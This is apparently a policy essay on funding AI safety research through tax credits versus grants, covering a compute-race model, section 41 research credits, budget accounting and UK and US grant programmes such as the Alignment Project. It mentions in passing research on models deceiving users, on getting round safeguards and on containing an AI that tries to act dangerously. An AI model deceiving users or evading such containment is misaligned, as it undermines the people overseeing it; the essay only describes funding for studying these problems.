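### Can cheaper research make a race more dangerous?

Arbel says that incentives like these have little downside. The racing model of Jensen and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. In this model, performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, and safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt every developer. Performance *p* and safety *s* follow two equations:

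*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ)

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of computing power that go to performance and safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each, and α and β measure how quickly each improves with more computing power. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. *s* is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so an *s* of 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one.

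If computing power becomes cheaper and a developer buys twice as much for both safety and performance, its safety odds are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise from 9 to about 10.7, and the chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 90 to 91.5 percent. If θ is 1.5, the odds fall to about 7.6 and the chance drops to 88.3 percent, even though the developer uses twice as much computing power for safety. Jensen and colleagues find that when the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes the race safer only if θ is below α/β. They checked this by solving the model for many sets of values but did not prove it in general. Nobody knows the value of θ, and they note that there is far less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does.

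Unlike the general subsidy in this model, a perfectly defined safety credit would lower the price of *X*ₛ alone. Jensen and colleagues do not calculate this case. The credit would probably make the race safer, but developers might also race harder, which would perhaps offset some of the gain. A developer collects its reward for winning only if no disaster happens, so a lower risk of disaster makes winning more attractive. If the credit is badly defined, developers can claim performance work as safety research. The more performance work they claim, the closer the credit comes to the general price cut that does harm when θ is high.

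The effect also depends on who receives the money. An ordinary credit favours profitable developers over rivals that make losses. In the model, this can improve safety if the profitable developer is also more productive, because a bigger lead lets it worry less about the race. But when θ is very high, the safest policy is to subsidise nobody. Subsidising the more cautious developer can backfire, because its rivals cut more corners to keep up than it would if they had received the money. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes work by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, whose model also has firms divide their resources between speed and safety. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on how many firms are racing.

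Jensen does not think changing prices is an especially promising way to improve safety. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, his summary of the model, he writes that a subsidy conditional on conduct, such as a discount for developers that pass a safety audit, is probably much better. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require a public policy document, which is a weak condition of this kind because a developer can meet it by writing down a plan. Tying the credit to an outside audit would be closer to what Jensen has in mind.

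### The position in Congress at the end of 2026

Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation package without a tax credit for AI safety research, and no bill pending in early December 2026 appears to create one. Lack of interest in AI doesn't explain this, since members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

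The safety bills rely mostly on rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of the largest models to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. The act came out of a broader bipartisan package by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The House Science Committee approved its share of that package over the summer, but none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating another bipartisan safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Where lawmakers have proposed public money for safety, they have tended towards direct spending. An Obernolte bill that the House Science Committee advanced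 in June would authorise funding for the federal AI standards centre (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

Most tax proposals would collect money from companies rather than give them credits. The Tax Foundation, a research group, describes an industry-funded "AI Horizon Fund" from Senator Mark Kelly and new taxes on automation from Senator Bernie Sanders. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the closest proposal to a conditional safety credit, a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would make data centres' tax benefits depend on meeting efficiency and sustainability standards. Congress could attach safety conditions to existing research credits in the same way, without creating a new credit.

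The political argument for a credit has also weakened since 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Arbel both argued for one when new rules looked unattainable. In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Crowell & Moring see support in both parties for mandatory risk frameworks, although a Republican president makes it uncertain what will become law. Later that month, lawmakers from both parties formed a caucus to write AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). Pending bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Supporters of a safety credit will then have to persuade the House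 Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee, which write tax law and have so far played little part in the debate over AI safety.

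## Can a tax credit reach universities and nonprofits?

Universities and charities generally owe no income tax, so they have nothing to subtract an ordinary tax credit from. Under a 25 percent credit for safety research, a profitable company that paid a researcher $200,000 could get $50,000 back, while a university that hired the same person for the same work would get nothing. American companies can carry unused research credits back one year or forward 20 years (Guenther 2022, *Federal Research Tax Credit*), but this wouldn't help a university, which won't owe tax in those years either.

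Universities and nonprofits do much of the safety work that developers have least reason to do. Their researchers study theoretical questions that may not improve any product for years, such as what it would take to prove a system safe. They evaluate models independently, and regulators have more reason to trust a test when the tester doesn't profit from the model. They also criticise developers, for instance by showing that a company's safeguards are easy to get around.

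### What does a company get for paying a university?

Public money can still reach these organisations through companies that pay them for research. The federal research credit is in section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code, and the current text appears in PolicyRisk's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities*.

If a profitable developer pays a university $1 million for contract research, only 65 percent of the payment counts towards the general research credit. The share is 75 percent for some nonprofit consortia that work for several companies, and 100 percent for university research on energy. Under the simplified version of the credit, which accounts for most of the money companies claim, the developer gets 14 percent of the amount by which its qualifying spending exceeds half its average qualifying spending over the previous three years.

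If the developer is already above that threshold, it gets 14 percent of $650,000, or $91,000. It must either give up part of its tax deduction for research or accept a smaller credit. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) set the smaller credit at 79 percent of the full amount, or $71,890. But the $650,000 also raises the developer's average, and so its threshold, for the next three years. This reduces its credits in those years by a total of half what it gained, leaving about $36,000.

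Section 41 also contains a separate 20 percent credit for basic research, meaning original scientific work "not having a specific commercial objective". It covers the part of a company's cash payments to universities and certain scientific nonprofits that exceeds a base amount. For companies that existed in the early 1980s, the base depends partly on what they spent then. For newer companies, including today's specialist AI developers, it is at least half of the current year's payments. So $500,000 of the $1 million earns this credit, and the other $500,000 counts as contract research.

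The table compares both kinds of payment with $1 million of wages for the developer's own researchers. All figures are in dollars.

| | Own researchers' wages | Contract research at a university | Basic research at a university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount that earns 20% | 0 | 0 | 500,000 |
| Amount that earns 14% | 1,000,000 | 650,000 | 500,000 |
| Full credit | 140,000 | 91,000 | 170,000 |
| Credit at 79% | 110,600 | 71,890 | 134,300 |
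| What remains after three years of higher thresholds | 55,300 | 35,945 | 106,650 |

The last column follows the literal wording of section 41, which counts all of the second $500,000 as contract research expenses. If only 65 percent of it counted, the credit at 79 percent would be about $115,000.

Only 65 percent of a university's bill qualifies for the credit, but contract research compares better with hiring than that figure suggests, because a company can't claim for its own researchers' office space, equipment or health insurance. Guenther cites an estimate that such excluded costs may make up a quarter to a half of business research spending. A $1 million in-house project might therefore contain only $500,000 to $750,000 of qualifying costs, compared with $650,000 for a university contract of the same size.

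Basic research earns a considerably larger credit, but companies hardly use it. According to Guenther, the basic research credit and a similar one for energy research together covered $426 million of spending in 2017, about 0.1 percent of all spending that qualified under section 41. Even the best case in the table is worth less than 11 cents per dollar in the long run, which gives a company little reason to fund research it doesn't otherwise want. The credit that Haykel describes for frontier developers is much larger, at 25 percent.

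Several restrictions also fit AI safety badly. Neither kind of payment earns a credit if the research takes place outside the United States or belongs to the social sciences, which rules out a good deal of work on AI governance. Contract research must be useful for developing or improving the company's own products or processes. It can't be routine quality testing or take place after commercial production has begun, so the credit may not cover an outside evaluation of a model already on sale. The basic research credit has no product requirement but covers only cash, so a developer can't claim it for giving academics free computing time or special access to its models, which they may need more than money.

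### Who sets the question and owns the results?

For contract research, the developer and the university must sign an agreement before the work starts. Under the regulation in the IRS's *Qualified research expenses*, the developer must have a right to the results and must pay even if the research fails. The developer's right need not be exclusive, so a university can insist on the freedom to publish its findings and let others use them. But the credit doesn't require publication, and a university that badly needs the money may accept worse terms. A payment that depends on success earns no credit, so a company can't use this route to subsidise a prize.

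Basic research leaves academics more freedom because the work has no specific commercial aim. The developer still chooses whom to pay, and both sides must sign an agreement, which can specify who owns the results. Academics can propose a study of how the developer's models deceive users, but the developer can decline to fund it.

A company can claim the basic research credit for money it gives to certain nonprofits that pass it on to universities. The nonprofit could then choose the projects, giving the company less direct control over the research, though the company could stop contributing if it disliked the choices.

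The energy research credit has a stronger safeguard. A company can claim 20 percent of everything it pays to a nonprofit energy consortium, with no base amount, and the money can be a contribution instead of payment for a service. The consortium must have at least five unrelated funders, and none may supply more than half of its funding for the year. If Congress copied this rule for AI safety, a $1 million contribution would earn a credit of $200,000, or $158,000 after the usual reduction. An evaluator that embarrassed one developer would still have other funders. A credit like this seems the most promising way to fund independent evaluation through companies, but it would work less well for findings that hurt the whole industry, such as evidence for stricter regulation.

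### What do donors get?

The tax system already subsidises universities and nonprofits through the charitable deduction, which lets donors subtract gifts from their taxable income. Subject to limits on deductions, a donor who pays 30 percent tax on an extra dollar of income saves $300,000 in tax by giving $1 million to a safety charity. The charity receives the full $1 million, and the public bears 30 percent of the cost in lost tax.

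The deduction suits theory and criticism better than the research credit does. The donor needs no business reason for the gift, and the charity can choose its own projects if the donor attaches no conditions. Philanthropy is also a major source of funding for independent safety research. But the deduction doesn't favour safety over any other charitable cause. It supports whatever interests people with large tax bills, so it doesn't help a good evaluator that no wealthy donor has heard of.

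Congress gives a company a larger tax break for buying research from a university under an agreement than for making an unrestricted donation. At the 21 percent corporate rate, a $1 million donation saves at most $210,000 in tax. A company that spends the same amount on research can deduct the cost and also claim the research credit. Its total saving is about $246,000 for contract research and $317,000 for basic research, after subtracting the later losses shown in the table.

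### Sending cash to organisations that owe no tax

A tax credit can also reach universities and nonprofits directly. In 2022 Congress created elective pay, which lets tax-exempt organisations receive certain energy credits in cash. The rules are in section 6417 of the tax code, which appears in PolicyRisk's *Elective Payment of Applicable Credits*. A university that installs equipment that qualifies for a $300,000 credit can ask the IRS to treat it as having already paid $300,000 in tax. Since it owes nothing, it gets the money as a refund. State governments, tribal governments and rural electric cooperatives can do the same.

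Elective pay covers 12 energy credits but not the research credit (section 41). Adding section 41 to the list would not be enough for safety nonprofits, because it covers research that a taxpayer does for its business. Congress dealt with a similar problem in the energy credits by treating a tax-exempt organisation's equipment as if the organisation used it in a business, and would have to do something similar for research.

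It would also have to change the rule on funded research. A company can't claim the credit for work that someone else's grant or contract pays for. Tax Notes explains that when one party pays for research and another carries it out, Congress thought only one of them should receive the credit. The rule prevents a double subsidy for companies, but it would remove most of the credit's benefit for a nonprofit. Suppose a nonprofit spends $4 million on safety research, including $3.5 million from grants for particular projects. A 25 percent credit would pay $125,000 with the rule and $1 million without it.

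Checking claims would be harder than it is for energy. An official can visit a solar farm, but would struggle to tell from a timesheet whether a mathematician spent March on AI safety. Section 6417 has some safeguards that Congress could reuse. The Treasury can require organisations to register before it pays them, and an organisation that receives too much must return the excess, plus 20 percent of it unless it had a reasonable excuse.

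The United Kingdom briefly paid a research credit to universities without meaning to. In 2013 it introduced a credit for large companies that paid out even when a company owed no corporation tax. Universities had not been able to use the previous relief, but some noticed that they qualified for the new one and applied. Times Higher Education's *Universities to lose lucrative R&D tax credit* reported that the government called this an "anomaly". The government barred universities and charities from claiming the credit for spending from August 2015.

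Universities and charities were excluded because the credit was meant to encourage research by businesses, according to *Corporation Tax* (2015) from HMRC, the British tax authority. HMRC estimated that fewer than 50 universities and charities were claiming. The exclusion covered their own research and their work as subcontractors, but not the spin-out companies they use to commercialise research. The scheme that replaced the credit in April 2024 is likewise for trading companies, according to HMRC's *Research and Development (R&D) tax relief* (2025).

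British companies could once claim tax relief for funding research at charities and universities if the research was related to their trade. Older HMRC guidance gives the example of a vaccine manufacturer contributing to a charity's work on an AIDS vaccine. An AI developer that funded an outside safety laboratory would be in much the same position.

A credit against payroll tax could also reach organisations that owe no income tax, because most nonprofits pay payroll tax on their employees' wages. In the United States, a young company with receipts below $5 million can use up to $500,000 of its research credit each year, for five years, against the employer's share of Social Security tax. Congress expressly excluded tax-exempt organisations, but it could change the law to include them.

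The benefit would be small. The employer's share of Social Security tax is 6.2 percent of wages up to a ceiling, so a nonprofit with 20 researchers who each earn $100,000 pays $124,000 a year. It could save no more than that, however generous the research credit was. A larger subsidy would require a cash payment.

### Is a cash credit just a grant?

A formula grant goes to every eligible organisation according to a fixed rule. A government could pay each safety nonprofit a quarter of its spending on researchers, and the nonprofit would receive the same amount whether the payment was called a formula grant or a refundable tax credit. The law that created elective pay even describes part of the money as "direct spending".

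Either version has an advantage over a grant for a chosen project, because no official or developer has to approve of the research question. An organisation that criticises officials and developers would get the same rate as everyone else. The money might also produce more additional research than a credit for companies would, because a charity has to spend the credit on its mission, while a company can keep it as profit. If a nonprofit puts a 25 percent credit back into research, $3 million of donations can support $4 million of work, assuming that donors don't respond by giving less and that the money arrives soon enough to pay salaries.

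The disadvantage is that nobody can turn down weak research. A large university could describe much of its existing machine-learning work as safety research and collect more than all the small evaluators combined. A partial subsidy also gives nothing to a new group that hasn't raised any money, which may have the most neglected idea.

A cash credit therefore has most of the strengths and weaknesses of a formula grant, and it requires the same definition of safety research. A science agency would probably apply that definition better than the IRS, since it employs people who can understand the papers. The better argument for using the tax system is that a credit can continue from year to year without a new vote on its funding, while an appropriated grant needs one.

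## How does a tax credit differ from a grant in the public budget?

Suppose Congress wants to put $100 million a year into AI safety research. The deficit rises by the same amount whether the Treasury pays out $100 million in grants or collects $100 million less in tax. But grants give Congress much firmer control over the total and let the public find out much more about where the money went.

### Following $100 million

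A grant programme normally requires two laws. An authorising act lets an agency run the programme and may set a spending ceiling, such as $100 million, but it usually provides no money. The agency can make awards only after Congress passes an appropriation, which typically covers one year and may be less than the ceiling or nothing. The agency then publishes a call for proposals, asks experts to review them and chooses the winners. A public database records who received each award and how much. Once the agency has committed all the money appropriated, even applicants with good proposals have to wait.

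Congress can create a tax credit with a single law. Official forecasters might expect a 25 percent credit to cost $100 million a year, based on $400 million of qualifying research. If the law sets no cap and companies claim for $1 billion of research, the government gives up $250 million, and Congress doesn't have to vote for the extra $150 million. AI developers' claims could easily exceed such a forecast, since Anthropic's safety computing alone would have earned the company a credit of very roughly $90 million for the first half of 2026.

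Companies claim the credit on their tax returns, often months after they did the research, and the IRS audits some of the claims. Federal law keeps the returns confidential, so a journalist could look up a $2 million grant to a university but not a $20 million credit to a developer.

The budget also records the money differently. An ordinary credit appears as lower revenue, but the refundable part of a credit counts as spending, as the National Taxpayers Union (2022) points out. If $40 million of the $100 million was paid in cash to organisations that owed no tax, the budget would show $40 million more spending and $60 million less revenue.

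### How the government estimates the cost

A tax expenditure is revenue that the government gives up through a special tax provision, such as a credit or deduction. A 1974 law requires the president's budget to include a list of tax expenditures. The Treasury Department's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027*, published in December 2025, estimates that the general research credit cost $36.1 billion in fiscal year 2025 and will cost $36.5 billion in 2026. It estimates a total of $476.9 billion for 2026 through 2035.

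The Treasury identifies tax expenditures by comparing tax provisions with two versions of a normal tax system. Letting companies deduct research costs immediately is a tax expenditure of $47.3 billion in 2026 under one version, but the other treats it as normal and counts it as costing nothing. Credits for particular activities are easier to classify, so a safety credit would almost certainly appear on the list of tax expenditures.

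When the Treasury estimates the cost of a tax provision, it assumes that nobody changes their behaviour and that the rest of the tax code stays the same, so the estimate is not the amount the government would gain by repealing the provision. If Congress repealed a safety credit, developers might move some engineers to product research that earns the general credit, and the Treasury would recover less than it estimated.

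Forecasts can also be far too low. When Congress made the research credit permanent in December 2015, the Joint Committee on Taxation (2015), whose staff estimate the cost of tax bills for Congress, forecast that the change would cost $15.6 billion in fiscal year 2025. The Treasury's figure for that year is more than twice as high. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the Joint Committee estimated the effect of a new law and the Treasury estimated the cost of an existing one.

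But much of the difference probably reflects real growth. Business-funded research rose from 1.82 percent of American GDP in 2015 to 2.56 percent in 2023, according to data in the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026). Congress also let companies keep more of the credit. The reduction now leaves them with 79 percent of the credit's full value, up from 65 percent before Congress cut the corporate tax rate in 2017. For several years, Congress effectively suspended the reduction.

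The cost of a safety credit could outgrow its forecast much faster. If qualifying research doubled every year, a credit that cost $100 million in its first year would cost $1.6 billion in its fifth.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of these figures against what companies claimed, because the newest public IRS data that the Congressional Research Service could find were for 2014, when companies claimed $12.6 billion. More recent estimates are close to each other. The Joint Committee now expects the credit to cost $188.9 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2029, and the Treasury's figures for those years add up to $196 billion.

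### How often does anyone review the results?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has asked for regular reviews of tax expenditures since 1994. In *Government Performance and Accountability* (2005), it repeated the request and recommended that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, work with the Treasury to schedule the reviews and decide which agencies should carry them out. OMB replied that evaluation was the Treasury's job because the Treasury had the data, while the Treasury deferred to OMB. In March 2025, OMB said it did not plan to act on the recommendation.

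GAO looked at 102 priority goals that agencies had set for themselves and found only one for which the agency had identified any relevant tax expenditures. GAO also compared a grant programme and a tax credit that were both meant to save petrol through cleaner vehicles. The Energy Department set a target for the grant programme of saving 850 million gallons in fiscal year 2014, and grant recipients had to report their results. The tax credit went to buyers of certain vehicles, and no agency collected data on how much petrol it saved.

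The layout of the budget also makes comparison harder. From fiscal year 1998 to 2002, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) showed tax expenditures beside spending on the same subject. OMB now considers this unhelpful for budgeting and puts tax expenditures in a separate chapter of the fiscal year 2027 budget, *Tax Expenditure Estimates*. A member of Congress who looked up federal spending on AI safety would find the grants but could easily miss the credit.

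The general research credit is better studied than most tax expenditures. The Congressional Research Service estimates that it raises research spending by 8.6 to 34.3 percent, depending on how strongly companies respond to lower costs. Congress designed the credit to reward only additional research, but the service concludes that the design failed and that a flat credit on all research would be just as well targeted. These findings concern how much research companies do. Reviewers of a safety credit would also have to determine whether the research made anyone safer, which tax returns don't show.

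### Is a tax credit spending in disguise?

Stanley Surrey, a Harvard law professor who ran tax policy at the Treasury in the 1960s, popularised the idea of a tax expenditure. He held that such tax breaks were government spending in disguise, and that many survived only because Congress did not question them as it does ordinary programmes. The economist David Bradford later joked that Congress could replace its weapons-buying budget with a "weapons supply tax credit" of the same size for arms makers. Taxes and spending would both appear to fall, but the army would have the same weapons. An essay published by the Cato Institute argues that the joke no longer works, because federal agencies actually award tax credits worth hundreds of millions of dollars to energy companies they have selected.

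In *The Integration of Tax and Spending Programs*, Weisbach and Nussim (2004) think that Surrey's approach addresses the wrong question. They treat the choice between the tax system and a spending agency as a matter of organisation once a government has decided on a policy. One agency should handle two tasks if they need close coordination, but separate agencies should handle them if each requires its own expertise. The earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages, suits the IRS fairly well on this view because the IRS already collects information on people's earnings.

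However, Weisbach and Nussim take the policy as given, while Surrey worried that a subsidy in the tax code would become a worse policy because nobody would check it. GAO's reviews suggest he was right about how American officials behave, but they are weaker evidence that credits should be replaced with grants, since Congress could order reviews of credits instead. Canada's government, for example, includes an evaluation framework and evaluations in its *Report on Federal Tax Expenditures* (2026).

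### Who would run a safety credit better?

The IRS can check whether a developer paid the salaries and computing bills in its claim, but it is poorly placed to judge whether the engineers worked on detecting deception or on making a chatbot more persuasive. *Tax Coordination*, a law journal article on social programmes in the tax code, argues that a shrinking budget forces the IRS to choose between hiring more auditors and training staff to understand these programmes. A safety credit would add to that problem, and the IRS would have to compete with AI developers for the experts it needed.

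A technical agency could judge the research better, but it depends on yearly appropriations, as the federal AI standards centre does. Even a small budget cut can greatly reduce the money available for new grants. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year and has promised $80 million of next year's money to projects already under way. If Congress cuts the budget by 10 percent and the agency keeps its promises, its money for new projects falls by half, from $20 million to $10 million. A tax credit would continue unchanged, which matters for research that takes several years.

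But that durability also protects a badly written credit. If a new training method made some of the research covered by the credit a routine part of product development, a grant agency could leave that work out of its next call for proposals. To remove it from the credit, Congress might have to amend the tax code, and the companies receiving the money would have good reason to resist. Congress can make grants more durable too, by appropriating several years of money at once.

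So Weisbach and Nussim's test suggests that a technical agency should decide what qualifies and the IRS should check the spending. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal leaves consulting technical agencies optional and doesn't mention advance certification or a cap on the total cost.

### Making a credit more like a budgeted programme

Congress has capped tax subsidies before. It limited one type of tax-credit bond for building schools to $22.4 billion over 2009 and 2010, according to the Treasury Department. It also caps the credit for employers who provide child care at $500,000 per company per year, or $600,000 for small businesses. A limit per company would be useful for AI safety because a few developers do so much of the spending. But if it were as low as the child care limit, the largest developers would reach it almost immediately, and the credit would then give them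 no incentive to spend more.

If the total credit is capped, the government needs a way to divide the money. Suppose the cap is $100 million and companies spend $1.6 billion on qualifying research, which entitles them to claim $400 million under a 25 percent credit. If the IRS reduces every claim proportionally, the actual rate is 6.25 percent. Companies wouldn't know this rate when they planned their research, so the credit would influence their plans less. Paying claims in the order they arrive would favor companies that file quickly. Choosing the best projects would avoid both problems, but it would turn the credit into a grant competition.

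With advance certification, a technical agency confirms that a project qualifies before the company can claim the credit. For example, employers who hired from certain disadvantaged groups could claim a tax credit only if a certificate confirmed that the worker belonged to one. The orphan drug credit instead covers only clinical tests that the Food and Drug Administration requires. An AI safety credit could work the same way if a regulator started requiring particular tests, but it would then pay partly for work that companies had to do anyway.

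Certification would add scientific judgement to the credit but also bring back some weaknesses of grants. If Congress cut the certifying agency's staff, applications would pile up. Funding the agency through fees instead would make it depend on the companies it judges. Certification could also delay urgent research at a developer. A workable compromise might be to let companies start research immediately and apply within 90 days, at the risk of rejection.

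Congress could answer part of Surrey's complaint by requiring companies that claim the credit to let the government publish their names, the amounts they received and short descriptions of their research. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes requiring developers to publish their findings, but not the amounts they claimed. Without the amounts, nobody outside the government could compare the findings with their cost, and companies lobbying to keep the credit would face less well-informed opponents.

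A sunset date makes a credit expire unless Congress renews it, which in theory forces a review. The history of the general research credit is discouraging. Congress created it in 1981 to last until the end of 1985, then passed temporary extensions until making it permanent in 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *Selected Recently Expired Business Tax Provisions* explains that Congress had been renewing such provisions for a year or two at a time. Congress renewed them in bulk, and the 2015 law also extended tax breaks for racehorses and motorsport venues, which suggests that it did not review each provision closely.

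The research credit had expired at the end of 2014, and the law that revived it in December 2015 applied to the whole of 2015. Companies had already done nearly all of that year's research by then, so the credit could have influenced their decisions only to the extent that they guessed Congress would renew it.

A sunset would work better if the law also specified who must evaluate the credit and what data they would receive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's ten-year sunset has no designated evaluator. Congress could require GAO to report after four years and give it access to the claims and the certifying agency's files. Because AI changes quickly, Congress could also make the list of qualifying research expire every two or three years, while letting the credit itself run for ten.

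## What have government grants for AI safety done so far?

The British and American governments have both made grants for AI safety research, and Canada and Australia support the Alignment Project, a fund that Britain runs. The sums are small by the industry's standards. The Alignment Project had raised more than £27 million (about $34 million) by the time it chose its first projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. That is less than a tenth of what Anthropic's computing for safety research cost in the first half of 2026, which was very roughly $360 million.

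| Programme | What it offers | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | Research grants | Calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024 |
| Systemic Safety Grants (UK) | Up to £200,000 per project | Closed to applicants, with 20 projects under way in May 2026 |
| Challenge Fund (UK) | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | Invitation to apply still online in May 2026 |
| Alignment Project (UK and partners) | £50,000 to £1 million per project, plus computing time | Closed after one round, with 60 projects chosen |
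| Safeguarded AI (UK) | Research funding | Open in October 2026 |
| National AI Research Resource (US) | Computing time, data and tools | A pilot, with bills in Congress to make it permanent |

### The National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation, which funds university research, started the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with two philanthropies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), the programme pays for rigorous approaches to the safety of autonomous systems that contain learning algorithms. Such a system should handle situations its designers didn't expect, and its operators should be able to tell when it starts to behave abnormally.

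Most of the researchers it has funded come from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. Control theorists work out how to keep a machine such as an aircraft within safe limits. Specialists in cyber-physical systems study machines that software controls, and people in formal methods try to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. These are good backgrounds for showing that a drone steered by a neural network won't hit a building, but they are less obviously suited to finding out whether a chatbot is deceiving its users, because nobody can specify honesty as precisely as "stay ten metres from the wall".

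The workshop's participants named two more areas as critical: theory that would give better guarantees about a learning algorithm at the design stage, and work to make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, more factual and logical. Companies are likely to neglect the theory, but a future call for proposals that emphasised factual accuracy would risk paying for research they were going to do anyway.

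### Britain's smaller programmes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The first grants it delivered were its Systemic Safety Grants, which it announced at an international AI summit in Seoul. AISI's *Grants* describes their subject as the risks that arise when financial markets, healthcare and energy grids come to rely on AI. A grant might fund a study of whether banks that all use the same model would sell the same assets at once. A developer has little reason to pay for such a study, because the losses from such a sell-off would fall on the financial system.

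AISI chose 20 projects to fund. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, an article for grant applicants, puts the total at about £4 million. Twenty grants would add up to £4 million only if each were the £200,000 maximum, so the real total may be lower.

The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 to universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad. It funds research on problems such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and ways around a model's safeguards. AISI asks applicants to propose research that wouldn't happen without the grant. This is the right condition for a subsidy, but AISI can't easily check it.

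The fund was designed to be quick, and if each stage runs to AISI's timetable, a researcher gets a decision about ten weeks after first applying. The money comes more slowly, because AISI normally pays monthly in arrears and only after researchers report on agreed milestones. This limits what the public loses if a project stalls, but a nonprofit with a £180,000 grant for nine months of work would need to find about £20,000 for the first month's bills. A university could do that easily, but a new group of independent evaluators might have to ask for an advance payment, which AISI allows in exceptional cases.

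It is unclear whether the Challenge Fund is still making awards. AISI's invitation to apply was still online in May 2026, but the latest event it advertised was a webinar in June 2025.

Safeguarded AI belongs to a different British body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams with expertise in formal verification and in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how structures fit together. Other teams work on how people and institutions would use the resulting systems. The research is much closer to the long search for provable safety guarantees than to work a developer could use in next year's product. ARIA still listed the programme as open in October 2026, so it is the clearest example of a British programme that is still running.

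### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million, as it reported in *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). The original call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, asked how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even when it tries to, and how to design a system that doesn't try. The first question is about containing the damage if alignment fails.

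Universities, nonprofits and companies could apply, as could researchers who had never worked on alignment. Successful applicants could also receive computing time from Amazon Web Services and advice from AISI's researchers. Private investors offered venture capital for ideas with commercial potential.

More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, wrote that around 100 were very promising and that funding them would take another £13 million to £17 million, and he publicly appealed for the money. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, helped raise the total by £12 million. The £27 million is therefore not all public money.

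AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the awards on 20 February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which gives the number of countries as eight. If the 60 projects shared all £27 million, the average award was £450,000.

Irving's estimate implied that £28 million to £32 million would cover all the promising applications, so £27 million might seem enough for more than 60 of them. Perhaps budgets grew as applicants developed their plans, or perhaps reviewers rejected some projects the fund could have afforded. The second explanation would mean that good proposals were scarcer than they first appeared.

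Canada contributes to AI safety grants partly through this fund. Its AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research both back the fund, as does Australia's AI Safety Institute. The February announcements say that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million but don't say how much Canada contributed.

### What did the Alignment Project fund?

One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is also an expert adviser to the Alignment Project. LawZero is developing a system called Scientist AI. Part of it tracks where web data came from and how trustworthy it is, to help the model separate fact from opinion and avoid copying bad behaviour from human writing. Another part has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker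 to have as little agency as possible, meaning it shouldn't pursue aims of its own. Companies that sell AI agents to carry out tasks have little commercial reason to develop a system like this.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make training more predictable. Today's optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training, produce strong models, but researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. In principle, researchers could use that distribution to estimate how likely training is to produce a particular kind of model, and then steer training towards a better one.

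The Stanford team will test the method at a larger scale and see whether it gives any practical control over the result. It will also test whether a change to the model speeds up training and improves performance. Success could therefore advance capability as well as safety, but a grant agency can fund the project without deciding how much of it counts as safety research.

A third project applies economics to AI. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues study how rules and information affect behaviour. They plan to model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time. They will also study what happens when designers choose what the system remembers and forgets, a form of control that employers don't have over human employees. The American research credit excludes social science, so a company probably couldn't claim it for funding this work.

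Ben Van Roy, also at Stanford, is developing a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system. In a second project, he, John Duchi and Ramesh Johari are studying what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford's department of management science and engineering.

These projects look well targeted because most of them are not closely tied to the products companies sell. Irving has argued that safety teams inside AI companies consider only a fairly narrow range of strategies. He helped run the fund, so he is not a neutral judge of whether it was needed. But OpenAI made a similar point when it contributed, saying that outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". It is still unclear whether these projects will work, and nobody could have known that when AISI chose them.

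### Why was there no second round that summer?

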